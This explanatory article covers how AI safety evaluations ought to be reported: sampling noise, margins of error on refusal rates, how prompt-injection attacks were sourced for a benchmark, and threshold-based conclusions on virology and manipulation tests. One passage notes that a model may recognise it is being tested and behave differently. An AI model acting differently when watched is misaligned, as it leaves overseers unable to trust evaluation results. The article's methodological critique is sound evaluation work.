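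Running a model several times reduces prediction noise, but the number of runs needed depends on the question. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models sometimes refused a prompt in one run and complied with it in another, and recommends at least three samples per prompt. Three may be enough to identify a model's usual response, but they are far too few to show whether it ever gives a harmful one. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 5% of the time will look safe in all three samples 86% of the time.

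If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, the resulting error is systematic, so neither more samples nor corrections for selection will remove it.

### What developers should report

A safety report should give the number of prompts, the number of attempts at each and the number of variants compared. Anthropic often gives the first two. For example, it ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, and Mythos 5 refused 90.7%. The table puts the highest score in bold, with a note that this ignores the margin of error. The standard error of one score could be from 1.2 points, if all the runs were independent, to 3.8, if each request always produced the same response. The 0.4-point difference is therefore no evidence that either model is safer.

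Readers also need to know how the testers found their attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, built a prompt-injection benchmark from attacks that people had submitted in public competitions. Models used in those competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark, because participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic now leaves those models out of the comparison. Otherwise, a new model could look safer just because nobody had been able to tailor attacks to it yet.

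The report should also identify the system that produced the answers. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, a safety filter passed most requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses. The overall attack success rate was 9.26%, but no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A user of the product needs the overall rate, while a researcher studying Fable 5.1 needs the rate for the requests it answered itself.

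When a safety evaluation compares a score with a threshold, small changes matter only if the score is near the threshold. When Anthropic updated the software for a virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Both models remained far above the expert average of 0.22, so the update didn't change the safety conclusion. On a longer virology task, by contrast, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, which is too close to support a firm conclusion by itself.

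Developers should decide in advance how to treat uncertain results. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but applies the safeguards for a model that could. For harmful manipulation, a version with reduced safety training scored within the range associated with a higher risk tier. Anthropic classified that result as inconclusive because the scores were near the test's maximum and the targets were simulated people. That classification is fair, but users can't tell from it which safeguards will apply. If developers set a rule before testing, users would know, and developers couldn't decide afterward that an unwelcome result doesn't count.
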